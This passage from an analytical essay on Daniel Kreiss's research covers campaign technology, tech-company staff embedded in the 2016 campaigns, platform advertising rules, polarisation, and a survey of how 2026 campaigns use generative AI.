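He also relied on Eitan Hersh's *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), for which Hersh used data from a major vendor to the Democratic Party. Campaigns had hundreds of pieces of information about each voter, but Hersh found that a few public ones, such as turnout history, party identification and demographics, were much more useful for predicting how people would vote. Campaigns had no reliable way to identify voters with divided loyalties or little knowledge of politics. A real campaign would therefore struggle to find someone like Carla, the undecided voter in the earlier city council example. Kreiss concludes that microtargeting probably works best for getting known supporters to donate, volunteer and vote. For example,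 one of Hillary Clinton's 2016 advertisements invited people to wish her a happy birthday, which would have appealed to few Republicans.

In March 2018, less than three months after the essay appeared, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The firm had boasted that it could target voters by personality, and many people feared that it had manipulated the election. Kreiss's essay does not mention the firm. Hersh's findings are a reason to doubt its boasts, but he studied a Democratic vendor's data from before 2016, and his work doesn't settle whether personality profiles can persuade anyone. The misuse of personal data was a serious wrong even if it changed no votes.

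Kreiss acknowledged that researchers lacked first-hand data from campaigns, consultancies and companies such as Facebook. This matters because even a small effect can decide a close election. He regards conflict between parties as a normal part of democracy and thinks microtargeting can help each side organise. But he worried that a constant supply of messages portraying opponents as dangerous and compromise as betrayal could teach people that only their own side is legitimate.

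### Objections, and the test of 2016

*Prototype Politics* reportedly won a 2017 award from the American Political Science Association's section on information technology and politics. Lilleker also considered it an important book, but he doubted that technology had been pivotal in the elections it covers. He suggested that Oprah Winfrey had probably done more than Facebook to make Obama a credible candidate in 2008, and that Romney may have lost swing voters in 2012 by dismissing nearly half the electorate. The Democrats' technology had not prevented their defeat in the 2014 midterms either. He wondered whether their openness to innovation would last, or whether it had depended on Dean as party chairman and then Obama as president.

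Without the idea of a "prototype", Kreiss would have no good explanation for why the Democrats started investing when they did, though Lilleker thought it didn't matter whether the term was useful.

Kreiss later criticised his first two books for not discussing gender, although both trace who got hired and who founded firms. Kreiss and Adams found that women made up only 32 per cent of technology staff on presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2016, and 25 of the 119 people who founded firms or organisations. Campaigns in a hurry hired people their staff already knew, who were mostly men. These personal networks, which in Kreiss's account spread new methods through a party, also kept many women out.

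The 2016 election was a harder test of Kreiss's argument. The law professor Nathaniel Persily wrote that, before the result, one might have said that Clinton had "improved on the model" of Obama's campaigns. Kreiss and Adams found 236 technology staff on her campaign and six on Trump's. Trump's victory does not refute Kreiss, who had never claimed that the party with better technology would win. His forecast that the Democrats would keep their advantage in experienced staff looks right, as far as a count of campaign employees can show.

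Trump's campaign had other sources of expertise, however. Deep Root Analytics, one of the 15 Republican firms in Kreiss's list, helped it identify television programmes popular with people who disliked Obama's health care law or wanted strict immigration rules. That fits Kreiss's view that firms carry knowledge from one campaign to another. But technology companies also sent staff to advise campaigns in 2016, so a candidate could get useful help without waiting for the party to train people over several elections. This makes a party's long-term investment less decisive than it seems in the book.

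Clinton's defeat was also the kind of loss that, on Kreiss's theory, should make a party look for a new prototype. Some Democrats did want a change of direction. In *Downgrading Data and Opening Up the Democratic Party*, Remensperger blamed consultants and a "fetishization of data" for the distance between the party's leaders and its voters. But one manifesto cannot show what the party as a whole concluded. If Democrats went on campaigning as before, that would be evidence against the theory.

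## From research on technology companies to comments on generative AI

In the summer of 2016, Kreiss took a team of researchers to the Democratic National Convention in Philadelphia to learn how campaigns were using social media. They found that Facebook had taken over a bar, Google was hosting talks by pollsters in an industrial building called the Power Plant, and Microsoft and Politico had a lounge with an oxygen bar. In *Hashtag Politics* (2017), an article in UNC's research magazine Endeavors, Kreiss recalled that he had never heard of technology companies working so extensively with campaigns. He wanted to know why they were spending the money.

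### What the companies did for the 2016 campaigns

He studied the question with Shannon McGregor, then at the University of Utah and now his colleague at CITAP. *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication* combines observations from the convention with interviews with staff at Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft, and with the digital and social media directors of presidential campaigns. Endeavors reports 14 interviews. In their BuzzFeed News essay on the research, *Forget Russian Trolls. Facebook's Own Staff Helped Win The Election*, Kreiss and McGregor mention "dozens", which may include interviews they did not use in the paper.

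Facebook, Google and Twitter had separate teams for Republicans and Democrats, and hired people with a background in each party's politics. These teams advised campaigns on what to put in their advertisements and whom to show them to, sometimes even helping choose a photograph for Instagram. They also prepared replies to likely attacks in debates and looked through candidates' calendars for speeches worth advertising around, according to the Benton Institute's *How Facebook, Google and Twitter 'embeds' helped Trump in 2016*. Google came up with the idea of livestreaming a day in Rand Paul's life, and his staff travelled to Silicon Valley to plan it. Kreiss and McGregor call such employees "quasi-digital consultants". Microsoft, by contrast, mostly supplied software, including the convention's email and livestreaming.

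The companies had three reasons to help. They earned more from advertisements that more people clicked on, so better campaign advertising meant more revenue. A presidential race also let them show their products to a worldwide audience. Finally, they wanted good relations with whoever won, since the winner might regulate them. Hiring partisans helped build those relations, because campaigns talk more openly to people they trust.

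Donald Trump's campaign had a small digital staff and made heavy use of the offer. Gary Coby, its director of digital advertising, told the researchers that companies wanting its business "needed to send bodies to us in Texas". A source told VICE News that Hillary Clinton's campaign, which had a much larger team, turned down similar help. Kreiss thought the companies could "level the playing field" between large and small operations. But Trump's campaign had the help of the companies' staff for only a few months, and they continued to work for Facebook and Google.

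The study is much better evidence of what the companies did than of what their help achieved. In their essay, Kreiss and McGregor argue that campaigns' routine use of Facebook mattered far more to the result than Russian advertising or fake news. They compare $1.1 billion of paid digital advertising with the $100,000 that a Russian "troll farm" spent on Facebook, but rightly admit that any claim about the effects is "speculation". Spending gives a rough idea of how many people saw the advertisements, but not of how many changed their minds, and Kreiss himself doubted that microtargeting changes many.

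### Who decides which advertisements run

The companies that advised campaigns also decided which of the campaigns' advertisements to accept. In *The "Arbiters of What Our Voters See"*, Kreiss and McGregor (2019) looked at how Facebook and Google made these decisions. They interviewed seven former employees of the companies and 11 people from campaigns, political organisations and consultancies. The article gives the total as 17 rather than 18, perhaps because one person had worked on both sides. They also had 45 emails between Facebook staff and two campaigns, one for president in 2016 and one for governor in 2017.

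Neither Facebook nor Google wanted to judge political speech, but both vetted advertisements and rejected some. Campaign staff thought Google had the clearer rules, and one Republican consultant said Facebook was about a presidential cycle behind. Neither company explained its decisions well. Facebook employees disagreed among themselves, and campaigns sometimes argued their case with them directly, which presumably favoured campaigns that knew whom to write to. Kreiss and McGregor wanted the companies to give campaigns and the public a proper way to contest decisions.

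One participant supplied all the emails, so they may not be typical. The evidence also stops in early 2018, before both companies introduced new measures. But the researchers sent a draft to a senior person at Facebook and to several interviewees, so people who knew the process could correct mistakes.

### Race-conscious platform policies

By 2021 Kreiss was also proposing rules for platforms. In *The Need for Race-Conscious Platform Policies to Protect Civic Life* (2021), Kreiss and CITAP researchers Bridget Barrett and Madhavi Reddi argue that platforms should stop treating all racial groups as if they faced the same threats. They call a policy "race-conscious" if it names particular racial groups, or refers to racial hierarchies or especially vulnerable populations. A "colour-blind" policy either ignores race or protects everyone in the same way.

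Facebook had recently stopped advertisers from targeting people by race. This made it harder to send Black voters false information about an election, but also harder to send them reminders to register. Kreiss and colleagues argue that platforms should distinguish between the two. They base their proposal on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which required extra scrutiny of changes to election rules in states with a history of racial discrimination. Under their **extra scrutiny standard**, a platform would look more closely at content and targeting that could do particular harm to groups that have faced such discrimination. It would then block voter suppression and allow registration drives.

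They compared the written rules of five platforms:

| Platform | Election integrity | Hate speech | Advertising content | Advertising targeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Colour-blind | Race-conscious | Race-conscious | Colour-blind |
| Twitter | Colour-blind | Race-conscious | Race-conscious | Colour-blind |
| Reddit | No policy | Race-conscious | Race-conscious | Colour-blind |
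| YouTube | Colour-blind | Colour-blind | Race-conscious | Colour-blind |
| Snapchat | Colour-blind | Colour-blind | Colour-blind | No policy |

The most important result, in the first column, is that none of the platforms' election rules mentioned Black voters, who have been the main target of voter suppression in the United States. The results in the advertising content column are less certain, because Kreiss and colleagues write that all the major platforms have colour-blind rules there but then describe four of the five as race-conscious. The labels can also depend on small differences in wording. YouTube's advertising rule counts as race-conscious because it mentions "systemic discrimination or marginalization", but its hate speech rule doesn't. The researchers also couldn't see how the platforms enforced these rules.

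Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had attacked Facebook for giving priority to detecting anti-Black comments, which he saw as abandoning neutrality. Kreiss and colleagues answer that a neutral rule has unequal results when some groups face much more abuse than others. This is a good answer on hate speech, but political advertising is harder because someone has to decide which messages are "pro-democratic", and the essay leaves this to the platforms. Two years earlier, Kreiss had found that Facebook and Google made such decisions opaquely and often without clear reasons, and the proposal would give them more discretion before anyone has fixed that problem.

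### Polarisation and inequality

Two years later, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) made a broader version of the argument in *A review and provocation*, writing that polarisation "might in fact be a necessary outgrowth of efforts to achieve democracy". Polarisation is the distance between groups, in their policy views or in how much they like and trust each other. Kreiss and McGregor were replying to the many scholars who regard it as a central threat to democracy and blame social media for some of it.

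They start from the fact that party loyalties in the United States overlap with race, religion and geography. The groups on each side have unequal power. When a weaker group demands equality, members of the dominant group often resist, and the two sides move further apart. Both the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter provoked this kind of backlash. In the less polarised past that some researchers seem to long for, Southern states denied Black citizens their rights, and both parties generally accepted it.

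Common survey measures don't capture this. On a "feeling thermometer", people rate how warmly they feel towards each party. Suppose one person gives the other party a low score because it supports equal rights, and another gives a low score because the other party tried to overturn an election. Both answers raise measured polarisation equally. Kreiss and McGregor think researchers should ask what each side wants, and in many cases should study anti-democratic extremism rather than polarisation.

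Kreiss and McGregor also doubt that platforms are the main cause of polarisation. One review of the research found that social media generally increased polarisation, but also found inconsistent results, vague definitions and too many studies of Twitter. Other work found the largest increases among people who used the internet least. Kreiss and McGregor want platforms to be "solving for democracy, not polarization". Platforms that tried to calm everyone down could hinder movements that depend on moral and emotional language.

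The criticism of the measures is convincing. The advice to platforms is harder to follow, because most political disputes are less clear-cut than Black Lives Matter against "Stop the Steal", the campaign to overturn the 2020 election. The article acknowledges that polarisation can also lead people to excuse their own side when it breaks democratic rules. This is dangerous even if the original cause was just. In 2017 Kreiss had worried about partisans denying their opponents' legitimacy, but he and McGregor asked here whether an anti-democratic opposition always deserves to be treated as legitimate. They call the answers "complicated" and do not give them.

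### Other collaborators

McGregor is Kreiss's most frequent co-author on platforms. Kirsten Adams studied women in political technology with him, and they co-wrote *Power in Ideas* (2021). In 2023 he moved beyond American campaigns with *Platforms, Power, and Politics*, a general introduction to political communication written with Ulrike Klinger and Bruce Mutsvairo. The Weizenbaum Institute describes the textbook as widely adopted.

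He edited *Media and January 6th* (2024) with McGregor, Khadijah Costley White and Rebekah Tromble. The book grew out of a conference CITAP held on the first anniversary of the attack. Its 22 chapters cover how the attack came about and how researchers should respond. The editors reject the idea that scholars should stay "above the fray", according to *Deepfaked Democracy*, a CITAP newsletter from early 2024.

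Several shorter works from 2023 and 2024, listed on his Hussman School profile, deal with the same threats. Kreiss and Jessie Hronešová compared how Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump present themselves and their supporters as victims. He and Heesoo Jang studied news coverage of candidates who denied election results in 2022. He and Sarah Jackson distinguished counterpublics, in which marginalised groups organise against their exclusion, from "defensive publics", which protect the position of dominant groups.

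### What Kreiss has said about generative AI

Searches found no dated statement by Kreiss on generative AI in his own words. He may well have made some, perhaps at CITAP's October 2026 panel on AI and the midterms. According to the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy, the panel was to discuss how campaigns generate content with AI, how voters look for information about candidates, local fears about data centres and jobs, and "what AI is and isn't". The organisers set these topics, so they aren't evidence of Kreiss's own views. One of the other speakers was Scott Brennen, who had helped him count campaign staff for *Prototype Politics* and now directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

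His colleagues' comments are easier to find, and readers could mistake them for a CITAP position that he shares. McGregor discussed AI on North Carolina public radio in early 2024, after a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice told people not to vote in a primary. She worried most about false information on when and how to vote, especially for new voters. She also pointed out that OpenAI banned political uses of ChatGPT without making clear what counted as political. She and Kreiss had described a similar problem with advertising rules in 2019, but the comment about AI is hers. In an Associated Press story carried by This Is Tucson, Francesca Tripodi, another CITAP researcher, called elected officials' use of AI images to spread racism "a huge problem."

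Some questions Kreiss asked in his older work also apply to AI. In 2017 he asked, "What rights do citizens have to know who's speaking to them" in an election. He was talking about digital advertising, so it would be wrong to quote the line as his view on chatbots.

### Do the 2026 midterms fit his account?

Campaigns' use of AI in 2026 is one way to test Kreiss's explanation of party differences. Kreiss did not propose this test, and he might disagree with its result.

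Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* has the most useful data. The survey had 68 respondents, all campaign professionals, split roughly equally between the parties. One of the organisers was Katie Harbath, whom Kreiss had interviewed about 2016, when she ran Facebook's work with politicians. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents used AI at least several times a week. They used it mainly to get more work done, do research and draft text, and only 23 per cent used it for voter targeting. Among Democrats, 82 per cent preferred Anthropic's Claude, while 74 per cent of Republicans mostly used OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 45 per cent of Republicans also used Grok, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats.

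This fits Kreiss's finding that campaign staff learn from people they have worked with, who are mostly in their own party, so a tool can become standard in one party and stay rare in the other. But Harbath suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon may have affected its standing with each party. The survey cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

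Kreiss set out to explain why one party became better than the other at using technology. A preference for Claude or ChatGPT doesn't put either party ahead, because any campaign can buy either one today. AI images and video don't give either party an advantage for the same reason. Sheppard (2026) points out in *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election* that anyone can now make campaign materials this way. In western North Carolina, the National Republican Congressional Committee paid for an advertisement that apparently used AI to show the Democrat Jamie Ager hosting a "drag queen barn dance", according to Bitzer (2026) in *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust*. An opponent could produce a reply just as cheaply. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it is still unclear whether such advertisements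 bring out voters.

AI conversations with voters are a more likely source of lasting advantage. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, whose campaign used chatbots to text voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each person cares about. Later candidates will inherit those records if they go into the party's voter file, but if they stay with a vendor, they may be as useless to the party as the canvassers' notes that sat in boxes after 2004. Parsi's case also gives reason to doubt that a party's advantage would last, since a candidate with few volunteers could reach many voters without any investment by his party.

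The survey provides little evidence on any of this. It included about 34 people from each party, so the figures for Claude and ChatGPT would be uncertain by around 13 to 15 percentage points even in a random sample, and this was an online survey of people who chose to answer. It did not measure what the parties spent, whether their AI tools connect to the voter file, or whether the tools won any votes. A single survey also can't show one party pulling ahead. That would require following the people who built these tools in 2026 to see what firms they start and who hires them for 2028, as Kreiss did for the campaigns of 2004 to 2012.
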